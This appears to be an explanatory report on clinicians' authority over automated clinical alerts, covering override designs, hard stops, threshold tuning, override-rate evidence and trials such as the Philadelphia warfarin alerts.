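# Clinicians' authority over automated alerts: override rights, tuning, time to respond, and the evidence that they improve care

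## How clinical alerts work and who controls them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Much of it is unobtrusive, such as a ready-made set of orders for pneumonia. An interruptive alert is a window that stops clinicians' work until they answer or dismiss it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large academic health system where interruptive alerts on inpatient wards appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, a little under five seconds each.

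Hospital staff also hear alarms from bedside monitors, which sound when a reading leaves its set range or a sensor fails. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) treats these separately from CDS alerts because their signals, settings and expected responses differ.

### From patient data to the clinician's decision

Two examples show how alerts work. One is the drug-interaction warning that appears when a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that clarithromycin can raise to toxic levels. The other is a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment.

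The drug interaction warning and the sepsis score both start from the patient's record. The warning needs the new order and the current medication list. The score needs vital signs and laboratory results, and the software recalculates it as new values arrive. Bedside staff influence both alerts through what they type and when, usually without meaning to. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and the clinical leads among them said that staff often enter vital signs some time after taking them, which delays any alert that depends on those values. One clinician described old entries that list itching from opioids as an allergy, so each new opioid order sets off an allergy warning.

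The rule or model comes next. An interaction warning uses a rule. The software looks up the two drugs in a table of known pairs, each graded by severity. There are thousands of pairs, so hospitals commonly buy the table, called a knowledge base, from a commercial publisher. Their choice affects which alerts clinicians see. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that replaced its commercial knowledge base with a cheaper one. The new one covered fewer drugs, and the hospital lost its warnings about duplicate drugs and about drugs unsuited to the patient's disease.

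Some hospitals write their own alert rules. In *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*, pharmacists used medication errors recorded between 2011 and 2013 to write rules for 150 drugs. The pharmacists in *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* drafted rules with explicit limits, such as 5 millimoles per litre for blood potassium, and a committee that included physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists had to validate the rules.

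A sepsis alert can rest on a rule, such as a count of vital signs outside their normal limits, or on a statistical model fitted to the records of past patients. The model produces a number, and someone must decide how high it has to be to trigger an alert. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes an early example of such a model, though it looked for unusual treatment decisions rather than sepsis. The model used the records of heart-surgery patients to estimate P(y|x), the probability that doctors take action y when the patient is in state x. The score for an actual decision was 1 − P(y|x), so a decision that doctors rarely made for similar patients scored high. The software raised an alert if the score passed a threshold and stayed above it at the next daily reading. A panel of 15 critical-care experts assessed 222 of these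 alerts. The share they judged to be true ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most extreme scores.

The vendor of the record system or the hospital's own analysts usually build such a model. Clinicians on the ward seldom do.

The third step is setting the threshold for triggering an alert, which is a severity grade for the drug warning and a score for sepsis. Vendors commonly supply a default, which the hospital accepts or changes. At Brigham and Women's, most alerts arrived as a bundle from outside vendors, unranked by importance. Specialty committees there decide on requests for new alerts, clinical leads review the requests from their own hospital, and informatics staff build and maintain the alerts. Before releasing an alert, the team runs it in silent mode, hidden from clinicians, for a few weeks to count how often it would have appeared.

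These groups want different things from a threshold. Patient-safety staff worry about missing a case, and a committee member described the balance as "heavy toward over alerting is better than under alerting." Content vendors want a complete list so that nobody can fault them for an omission. Clinicians want fewer false alerts. Khan and Schnipper propose that clinicians be able to reset the sepsis threshold for an individual patient, such as one with severe heart failure whose blood pressure always sits around 90/50.

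Tuning an alert means changing its rule, threshold, recipient or timing, or retiring it. Tuning authority is the recognised power to decide on such changes, not just suggest them. Frontline clinicians at Brigham and Women's could request an alert or type a comment into one, but committees made the decisions. Khan and Schnipper studied only that hospital, and interviewed just 15 of the roughly 444 frontline clinicians they had emailed. A similar arrangement existed at another American hospital, where a pharmacy manager interviewed for *Finding the ‘sweet spot’ between customisation and workflows when optimising ePrescribing systems* said that any change to a drug's configuration had to go before an adult, paediatric or oncology committee. An interviewee who oversaw several hospitals reversed local changes to alerts to keep them uniform.

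Informatics staff then choose who receives the alert and how it appears, within the limits of the vendor's product. An interaction warning normally goes to whoever places the order. A sepsis alert may go to the nurse, the doctor or a separate response team. When the record does not list the care team properly, alerts reach the wrong people. One clinician asked why the prescriber had to handle a reminder about antiseptic wipes when a nurse could order them. The screen may show a passive line of text, an interruptive alert, or a hard stop, which the user cannot dismiss without changing the order or getting outside permission. Staff can also suppress an alert for a given patient, user, unit or period. In the Brigham system, the pop-up was among the easiest and cheapest formats to build, which partly explains why there are so many.

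The bedside clinician normally decides only at the last step. The doctor ordering clarithromycin can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, which means proceeding despite it. An override may be right or wrong. Dismissing a sepsis alert takes a click, but acting on it requires someone to examine the patient, draw blood and perhaps start antibiotics. This work depends on response capacity, the staff time available to assess alerts and act on them.

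### What a threshold does to 1,000 patients

Three measures describe how well an alert separates sick patients from well ones. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it stays silent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, and it is the figure closest to what a clinician experiences. It depends on how common the condition is:

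positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients, or 50 people, have sepsis. An alert with 80% sensitivity fires for 40 of them and misses 10. At 90% specificity, it also fires for 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis. Staff receive 135 alerts, of which about 30% are true. The table compares this with a higher threshold on the same score, and with a hypothetical better algorithm that removes the same false alerts as the higher threshold without losing any true ones.

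| | Sensitivity / specificity | Alerts | True | False | Cases missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 80% / 90% | 135 | 40 | 95 | 10 | about 30% |
| Higher threshold | 60% / 97% | about 58 | 30 | about 28 | 20 | about 51% |
| Better algorithm | 80% / 97% | about 68 | 40 | about 28 | 10 | about 58% |

Raising the threshold cuts the number of alerts by more than half and makes each one more likely to be correct, but it also doubles the number of missed cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case causes, what else might catch it, and what staff do with the time they save. Weighing these factors takes judgment, so it matters who sets the threshold.

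Prevalence matters as much as the threshold. If the hospital moves the original alert unchanged to a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

An alert can be correct without being useful. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it," referring to the sepsis alert, and others agreed that it rarely gave them new information. Similarly, the ward pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* rated most of the medication alerts they checked as correct in content, but only a minority of the correct ones mattered for the patient.

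### Override rates

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reported the broadest range in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies from a search covering 2000 to early 2019. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. For drug-interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint without peer review, put the pooled figure at 79.8%, with single studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. Rates vary so much that a pooled average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. There is also little sign that the problem has gone away. In *Characterization and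 validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, clinicians overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

Many overrides are appropriate. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides to be appropriate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled overrides of interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode most often, and even there 338 of 496 were appropriate. But one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events for every 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. An override rate of 90% could therefore reflect sound judgement or danger, and reviewing the patients' charts is the only way to tell which. Acceptance rates are ambiguous too, because they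 count a clinician's error in following a bad alert as a success.

The rate also doesn't measure alert fatigue, the decline in attention after exposure to many useless alerts, because a single percentage can't show a change over time. Chaparro, Beus and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Decision Support Stewardship*, quote a description from 1968 of a user who is impressed by the first drug warning, annoyed by the tenth and insulted by the twentieth. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has validated this measure yet.

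Clinicians also dismiss alerts for reasons other than fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that fired whenever physicians opened the medication review before the pharmacists had finished their part. Even a rested, attentive doctor would dismiss it. Format also has a large effect. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions at its mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. Acceptance also varies by recipient. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, emergency clinicians accepted 96% of genetic warnings about painkillers, while rheumatologists accepted 43%.

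### Which outcomes count for most

Studies of alerts report four kinds of result, of which alert counts are the weakest evidence. Counts measure alert burden, meaning the number of alerts and the time they take, but which group has the highest burden depends on the denominator. Chaparro and colleagues compared six academic children's health systems and found that nurses had the highest burden per 100 orders, while pharmacists had 3.1 times the burden of any other group per clinician per day. Counts are also weak evidence because a hospital can reduce them to zero by switching off every alert.

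Acceptance and override rates rank next as evidence, with the weaknesses already described. Hospitals still rely on them. An informatics staff member at Brigham and Women's, for example, called an alert that clinicians accept 20% of the time "a really good" one. Process outcomes are better evidence because they show what clinicians did, such as which orders they changed or how long they took to give antibiotics. Chaparro and colleagues mention one practical measure, which is whether the intended action followed within an hour of the alert.

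Patient outcomes, such as harm, length of stay and death, rank highest but are the hardest to attribute, because staffing, other projects and the mix of patients change at the same time. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of the 44 studies they reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with a search to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven. Fewer alerts and higher acceptance show that a hospital's staff are less bothered, which is useful, but do not yet show that patients are safer.

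This report tests the claim that institutional changes have done more for care and for patients than better algorithms have. An institutional change affects who may refuse, silence or revise an alert, or how much staff time is available to act on it. Algorithms improve when their calculations are changed to separate sick patients from well ones more accurately. The two kinds of change overlap when clinicians use their authority to tune a rule.

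## The power to override a single alert

The smallest power a clinician can have over an alert is to override it once, for one patient, without changing the rule that triggered it. Hospitals differ in how hard they make this. Each extra step stops some bad orders that a hurried doctor would have pushed through, but also delays some good ones.

### Five degrees of refusal

A passive notice is the easiest alert to refuse, since clinicians can keep working without touching it. A pop-up that closes with one click takes slightly more effort to refuse, but the click doesn't show whether anyone read the text.

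In the third design, the clinician must state a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes one such alert, about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians could defer the alert to the next visit or override it by picking a justification from a list, such as a plan to repeat the measurement or to talk to the patient. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a variant at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where physicians entered a password to override drug interaction alerts, in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Entering a password takes more effort than clicking, but it doesn't provide a second opinion.

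In the fourth design, the clinician can go ahead only after a second person agrees. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* lists a pharmacist or a medical specialist as the usual choices. This moves part of the decision to someone who may know more about the drug but less about the patient, and it works only if that person can be reached. The fifth design allows no override, so the clinician must change or abandon the order. Some hospitals go further and remove the option from the ordering screen. The studies of such removals in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* all reported fewer laboratory tests and lower spending.

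Researchers don't agree on what to call these designs. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts both the fourth and the fifth as hard stops. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that clinicians must answer before they continue, which would include an alert that accepts any reason. Anyone comparing results for "hard stops" therefore has to check what each alert let clinicians do.

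### A near-hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a hard stop in a randomised trial published in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already telephoned prescribers who ordered the two together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), a later account of the trial, reports that some clinicians still prescribed the pair.

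The team randomly assigned half of 1,981 eligible resident physicians and nurse practitioners to a new alert and the other half to the existing system of telephone calls. The final analysis covered 1,971. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* lists three triggers for the alert: ordering the antibiotic for a patient with an active warfarin order, ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, and ordering both at once. Clinicians read in the pop-up that the order could not go through and that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

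Clinicians ordering warfarin were instructed to stop the antibiotic first, after which the warfarin order would go through. Those who urgently needed the antibiotic were instructed to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians could also get past the alert without a pharmacist by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immunity, but they did so for only seven alerts. These two exceptions made the stop "nearly" hard. The pharmacy route required approval by a second person.

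The main outcome was whether the clinician avoided reordering the drug in the ten minutes after the alert. For the control group, the team applied the same test to orders that would have triggered the alert. Clinicians avoided reordering after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group and after 13.5% of the 148 such orders in the control group. After the team adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were still 88% lower with the alert. Few alerts in the literature have changed prescribing that much.

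The ten-minute measure has flaws, though. HealthExec reports 83 reorders in the intervention group, 78 of them for warfarin. A clinician who followed the instructions, stopped the antibiotic and then reordered warfarin may have counted as a failure, which would understate the alert's effect. In the control group, a pharmacist's call that came after ten minutes could not have counted as a success, which would overstate the effect. The measure also counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

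The effect also faded. Clinicians responded as intended most often in the first three months and steadily less often after that, although the two groups still differed at the end. Only 55 of the 985 clinicians in the intervention group ever triggered the alert, about three or four times each on average, so the volume of this one alert probably does not explain the decline, and they may instead have learned how to get past it.

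Before the trial, the university's ethics board doubted whether it was right to withhold the alert from the control group, because the alert's benefit seemed so obvious. It approved the study on condition that the investigators check every month for harm. They looked for patients who had to wait for an antibiotic they needed or whose warfarin was stopped by mistake, and found four in the intervention group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin.

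The ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of its planned seven months, because it judged these delays serious and was concerned about the danger of more. Of the 52 patients whose care triggered alerts in the intervention group, four missed or waited for treatment. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, stated that none of the four came to harm.

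The pop-up's wording may have contributed to the two warfarin delays. A clinician whose patient needed both drugs could override the alert by calling the pharmacist, but the pop-up explained only how to get the antibiotic, not how to keep it while adding warfarin. It is uncertain whether better wording would have prevented these delays. Clearer instructions could not have solved the whole problem, because the other two patients went without the antibiotic even though the pop-up explained how to get it.

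The trial can't show whether patients were better off. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that somebody would have to go through the records of patients who received both drugs and count the bleeds. Without that count, the large change in prescribing can't be weighed against the four delays. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a later review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, but clinicians can do what an alert recommends and still leave the patient worse off. The review singles out two exceptions to the generally favourable results for patients. One is the Philadelphia delays, and the other is a study of an alert intended to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose.

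### Does asking for a reason help?

Strom's group ran a second trial at the same time, with a milder design. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen that also raise the risk of bleeding. The intervention group had to respond to a custom-made alert, while the control group saw the commercial software's passive alert. According to the University of Pennsylvania's registry entry for the trial, *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, the hypothesis was that prescribers who had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding would be significantly less likely to order the two together.

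| | Warfarin and antibiotic | Warfarin and painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Near-hard stop: call the pharmacist or enter one accepted reason | Pop-up that required a response |
| Comparison | Pharmacist telephones the prescriber | Passive commercial alert |
| Clinicians | 1,971 | 1,963 |
| Period | August 2006 to February 2007 | August 2006 to December 2007 |
| Did not reorder, new alert | 111 of 194 (57%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
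| Did not reorder, comparison | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for reordering (95% confidence interval) | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the new alert. The painkiller trial found no benefit from the required response, and its confidence interval runs from about a 30% reduction in the odds to more than a doubling. That range rules out a benefit nearly as large as the near-hard stop's, but not a modest one.

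Nobody has randomly assigned the two designs for the same drug pair, so the table can't establish that a stated reason achieves nothing while a second person's approval achieves a great deal. Both trials took place at the university's hospitals with the same kinds of clinician, which makes them easier to compare, but their drug pairs and comparison groups differed. The near-hard stop also carried a blunt prohibition, which may have persuaded some clinicians by itself.

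A 2013 study in the *BMJ* was more favourable to requiring reasons for overrides. Roshanov and colleagues compared 162 randomised trials of decision support by meta-regression, which treats each trial as a data point to find features associated with success. Systems that required clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice did better than those that did not.

This is an association, even though every trial behind it was randomised, because the trials randomised who got a system, while developers chose whether it would require a reason. Developers who required one may also have picked more important alerts, sent fewer of them, or had stronger backing from senior doctors. Strom told HealthExec that most studies in favour of computerised decision support came from organisations that had written their own software and fitted it to their own way of working. If such organisations also asked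 for reasons more often, the requirement would look effective even if it did nothing. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only where the original papers recorded them.

The painkiller trial comes closer to isolating the effect of requiring a reason, so it deserves more weight on that narrower question. But it covers only one drug pair in one health system. Requiring a reason could still help where clinicians usually agree with the alert and need only a moment to notice it.

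The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are another way to judge the design. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found 177 different reasons on the menus of ten sites, which each offered between 3 and 100. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories made up 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. When a clinician chooses the first, someone still has to order any blood test later, and the menu does nothing to make that happen. Informatics staff can search the recorded reasons to find faulty rules, and an employer or a court may ask to see them, but neither use makes the current order safer.

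Requiring a reason for an override can also cause harm by itself. At an English hospital, an alert about the risk of blood clots appeared for every medicine a doctor prescribed, and the prescription did not go through until the doctor completed a risk assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. Doctors interviewed for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* described delays to urgent drugs. One had forgotten to press the button for one prescription in a batch, and learned that the patient's potassium replacement had not gone through only when a colleague came to ask about it.

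### Hard stops in other settings

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured care delivery found an improvement. The successes included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic drug reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for lower back pain. Of the studies that measured patients' health, only half had positive results.

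These tallies need some caution, because they give a small uncontrolled study the same weight as a large trial, and because hospitals are more likely to write up an alert that worked. It is more useful to compare hard stops with soft stops, which the reviewers define as alerts that clinicians can override by entering a reason. Four studies did this, and three favoured the hard stop. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, and found that both designs worked better than no alert but neither worked better than the other. One of the four looked at a result beyond the order itself, and found that a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop. None compared rates of adverse events. The review therefore supports the claim that hard stops change behaviour more than soft stops do, but leaves open whether they are safer.

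Clinicians who can't refuse an alert sometimes avoid it. Of the ten studies that reported on users' experience, three found poor acceptance. In one, the hospital put a hard stop on a note template so that doctors would record the purpose of chemotherapy. Documentation did not increase, and doctors reported that they avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to avoid the threshold. In the third, doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often did it the fastest way, even when that produced a contradictory record. Any other alert that uses the same fields then relies on false entries like these.

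Clinicians accepted an alert more readily where the hospital had involved users, revised the alert several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stop because it rarely appeared.

### When clinicians override wrongly

The case against unlimited override is based on studies in which reviewers used patients' charts to judge each override. In the usual method, as Poly and colleagues describe it, a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and earlier studies. Reviewers then check the clinician's stated reason against the criteria and the chart. If a doctor said they overrode a warning because the patient had taken the drug combination safely before, the reviewer looks for evidence of that.

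Two reviewers who apply the same criteria tend to agree on whether an override was appropriate, but criteria may differ between studies. Poly and colleagues' table includes two studies set in intensive care during the second half of 2016. Both found about 83% of allergy overrides appropriate, but one found 82% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate and the other found none. The gap could come from different alerts or different criteria, and in either case a hospital can't assume that a figure from elsewhere applies to its own overrides.

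The 82% figure comes from the intensive care study by Wong and colleagues described in the previous section, in which adverse events were about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. The study covered adults in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital between July 2016 and April 2017, according to HealthExec's *Inappropriately overriding EHR alerts leads to a 6-fold increase*. *Why Providers Must Heed EHR Decision Support Alerts* (Marbury, 2018) gives the sample as 2,448 overridden alerts from 712 patient encounters. The reviewers judged about four in five of the overrides appropriate.

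That share and the study's adverse event rates allow a rough estimate of the benefit and burden of a hard stop. Out of 100 overrides, the 80 appropriate ones would come with about 2.2 adverse events and the 20 inappropriate ones with about 3.3. If a hard stop could bring the inappropriate group down to the rate of the appropriate one, it would prevent nearly three events per 100 overrides, including some potential events that hurt nobody. Clinicians would also have to argue for the 80 appropriate overrides.

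Even three may be an overestimate, because clinicians were not randomly assigned to override well or badly. Inappropriate overrides may have been more common among sicker patients or for more dangerous drugs, and some of those patients would have had an adverse event whatever the doctor did. Still, five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed tracked adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. Inappropriate overrides probably do cause harm, but how much is uncertain.

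A hard stop is only one possible response to inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians overrode drug-interaction alerts inappropriately more often than any other type, although other types had higher override rates overall. They argue that fatigue would have produced similar override rates across all types. Clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were, perhaps because the alert displayed the danger poorly. In that case, stating the severity more clearly would address the problem and leave clinicians free to override the alert. There is little evidence for choosing between these explanations, because only three of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported inappropriate override rates.

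### Which alerts justify a hard stop

A hospital deciding whether to turn a dismissible alert into a hard stop should look at the orders that clinicians now push through. Let p be the share of those overrides that are wrong, H the average harm when a wrong order goes ahead, and D the average harm when the stop holds up a right one. If the stop blocks right and wrong orders equally often, it does more good than harm when

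p × H > (1 − p) × D

With one override in five wrong, as in the intensive care study, a hard stop is worthwhile only if a wrong order does more than four times as much harm as a delay (H > 4D). With nine in ten wrong, it is worthwhile as long as a delay does less than nine times as much harm as a wrong order (D < 9H). The formula doesn't include the overall override rate, so a rate of 95% is not a reason for a hard stop.

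This counts against hard stops for whole categories of alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, recommends hard stops for the more serious grades of drug interaction and allergy, and for egg allergy. But reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected judged between 63.4% and 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. With a hard stop, clinicians would have to make a phone call before acting on many of those sound decisions. Alerts of the most serious grades may well be right more often than allergy alerts as a whole, but a hospital should confirm that from its own charts before imposing a hard stop. It would be better to start with the Saudi study's main recommendation, which is to revise the rules that generate the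 alerts.

Two kinds of order seem to pass the test. The first is an order that is almost never right, such as one to inject the chemotherapy drug vincristine into the fluid around the spine, which is usually fatal and benefits no patient. The rule would have to cover exactly that mistake. The Saudi hospitals already had a vincristine alert adapted to local practice, but clinicians still overrode it at a high rate, so the researchers recommended revising its thresholds. The second is an order where a delay does the patient little harm, such as a repeat of a laboratory test from the same morning. Here D is close to zero, so the hospital can accept blocking a few tests that the doctor did need.

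Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fits neither description. The combination is dangerous, but some patients need both drugs promptly, and a rule based only on drug names can't identify them. For an interaction like this, the better-supported choice is an alert that the clinician can override, followed by a pharmacist's check. Pharmacists at the Philadelphia hospital already called clinicians about the combination. The control group's results suggest that this is a weaker barrier than a block, but it doesn't delay a critically ill patient's treatment while someone tries to get the block lifted by phone.

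If a hospital does want a harder stop, requiring a second person's approval is safer than an absolute block, because a pharmacist who answers at once can release a sound order and keep D low. The Philadelphia trial shows that an approval route alone is not enough. A hospital would also need somebody on call at all hours, directions in the alert for every drug that can trigger it, and a regular check for patients who went without treatment. The monthly checks uncovered the four delays.

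Both Philadelphia trials tested fixed rules about drug pairs, so they are only an indirect guide to alerts from predictive models, but the same reasoning counts against hard stops for these alerts. The hypothetical sepsis alert in the previous section was right about 30% of the time, and there is no bad order for the software to block. A hard stop could only keep staff from opening the record, or from doing some other task, until they responded. For the other 70% of alerts, this would take time from patients who don't have sepsis and might need something else. A nurse or doctor who has examined the patient also has information that the model lacks. Staff should be free to reject such a score until their hospital can show that they are usually wrong when they do.

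## Letting individual clinicians set or silence their own alerts

A clinician who overrides an alert will see the same warning again with the next order or the next patient. Some systems therefore let clinicians choose in advance which alerts they will see. These choices leave the shared rule unchanged, so no committee has to approve them, but colleagues don't benefit from them either.

### What one person can change

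Some of these settings apply to an individual user. With a severity filter, a doctor sees only warnings above a grade he or she has chosen, for all of his or her patients. With alerts on request, the software shows nothing until the doctor asks for a check.

Other settings apply to a particular patient. Snoozing postpones an alert to one clinician about one patient for a fixed time. At the bedside, a nurse can change a monitor's limits, for example raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 135 beats per minute for a patient whose heart normally beats at 125. Hospitals usually fix a monitor's other settings as defaults for a whole unit. Staff in the intensive care unit described in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* had silenced the alarm for certain extra heartbeats but kept a visual signal. They had also lowered the oxygen limit from 90%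 to 88% and lengthened the delay before that alarm sounds from 10 to 15 seconds.

Alert settings for a user and for a patient carry different risks. A filter that a doctor applies to their own alerts also affects patients the doctor has not yet met. A setting for one patient is based on what a clinician knows about that patient, but the next nurse or doctor on duty inherits it and may not know why it is there.

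Some clinicians in Boston told Khan and Schnipper that they wanted to set or silence their own alerts. One wanted to see only the alerts they had found useful, "rather than a pre-populated set that is the same across every user." The same clinician wanted to choose which formula the software used for the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery that some drugs prolong, and to be able to minimise an alert and return to it later. Another wanted a note about a patient's usual blood pressure to suppress the sepsis alert. Khan and Schnipper suggest that hospitals could also adjust an alert's logic to a clinician's expertise. The interviews show that some clinicians want these options, but nine of the 15 frontline clinicians were trainees in internal medicine, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to volunteer. One randomised trial has tested whether such options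 help.

### Automatic alerts and alerts on request

Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision*, randomly assigned 28 family doctors in Montreal to one of two versions of the same prescribing software. The doctors had already used the software on handheld devices for a year. The software checked each patient's drugs against one another and against the patient's age, allergies and illnesses, and graded problems from level 1, which doctors should avoid in all patients, to level 3, which they should monitor or avoid if possible.

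Doctors in both groups started with alert levels 1 and 2 switched on. They could add level 3 or keep only level 1, and they could suppress any single alert they disagreed with. To override an alert, they had to pick a reason from a menu. In the automatic group, the software marked problem drugs when the doctor opened the chart, and it displayed alerts when the doctor sent or printed a prescription. In the other group, doctors saw alerts only after clicking on "drug review". Because both groups could filter their alerts, the trial compares automatic alerts with requested ones and can't show whether being able to filter them helps.

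| Over six months | Automatic alerts | Alerts on request |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 14 | 14 |
| Patients | 1,899 | 1,550 |
| Doctors who changed their severity setting | 7 | 3 |
| Prescribing problems | 6,505 | 4,445 |
| Not seen because of the severity setting | 4,402 (68%) | 2,524 (57%) |
| Not seen because the doctor did not use the software | 1,435 (22%) | 1,320 (30%) |
| Seen by the doctor | 668 (10%) | 41 (0.9%) |
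| Prescription changed, as a share of problems seen | 81 (12%) | 31 (76%) |

Doctors who had to ask for alerts hardly ever asked. Going by the figures, they didn't look at about 560 problems that they could apparently have seen with one click. When they did ask, they changed the prescription three times out of four, probably because they already suspected something. The weakness of alerts on request is that doctors have no reason to ask about interactions they have forgotten. Tamblyn and colleagues cite earlier research in which even doctors confident of spotting important drug problems correctly identified only 51% of them.

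At the end of the trial, the share of patients with at least one prescribing problem was about the same in both groups (odds ratio for automatic alerts 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.32). As the table shows, the two groups together changed 112 prescriptions in response to nearly 11,000 problems, or about 1%, so neither version could have had much effect on the total.

One type of problem, prescriptions for two drugs of the same class, became less common with automatic alerts (odds ratio 0.55). But the doctors who got automatic alerts changed only seven prescriptions after alerts of this type, which seems too few to explain the result unless the alerts also taught them to avoid duplicates in the first place. Drugs unsuited to a patient's disease were more common in the automatic group (odds ratio 1.29). With only 28 doctors, chance differences between the groups could also have affected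 the results. In the year before the trial, the doctors in the automatic group wrote 29 electronic prescriptions per 100 visits, and the others wrote 16.

A severity filter is useful only if its grades separate the alerts that matter from the rest, and in this trial they did not. Doctors in the automatic group changed the prescription after 7 of 57 alerts at level 1 (12%), 62 of 492 at level 2 (13%) and 12 of 117 at level 3 (10%). Five of the 14 doctors in that group restricted themselves to level 1, while two chose to see everything. Most of the hidden problems were hidden by the default rather than by a doctor's choice, because the default excluded level 3, which accounted for more than half of all problems before the trial.

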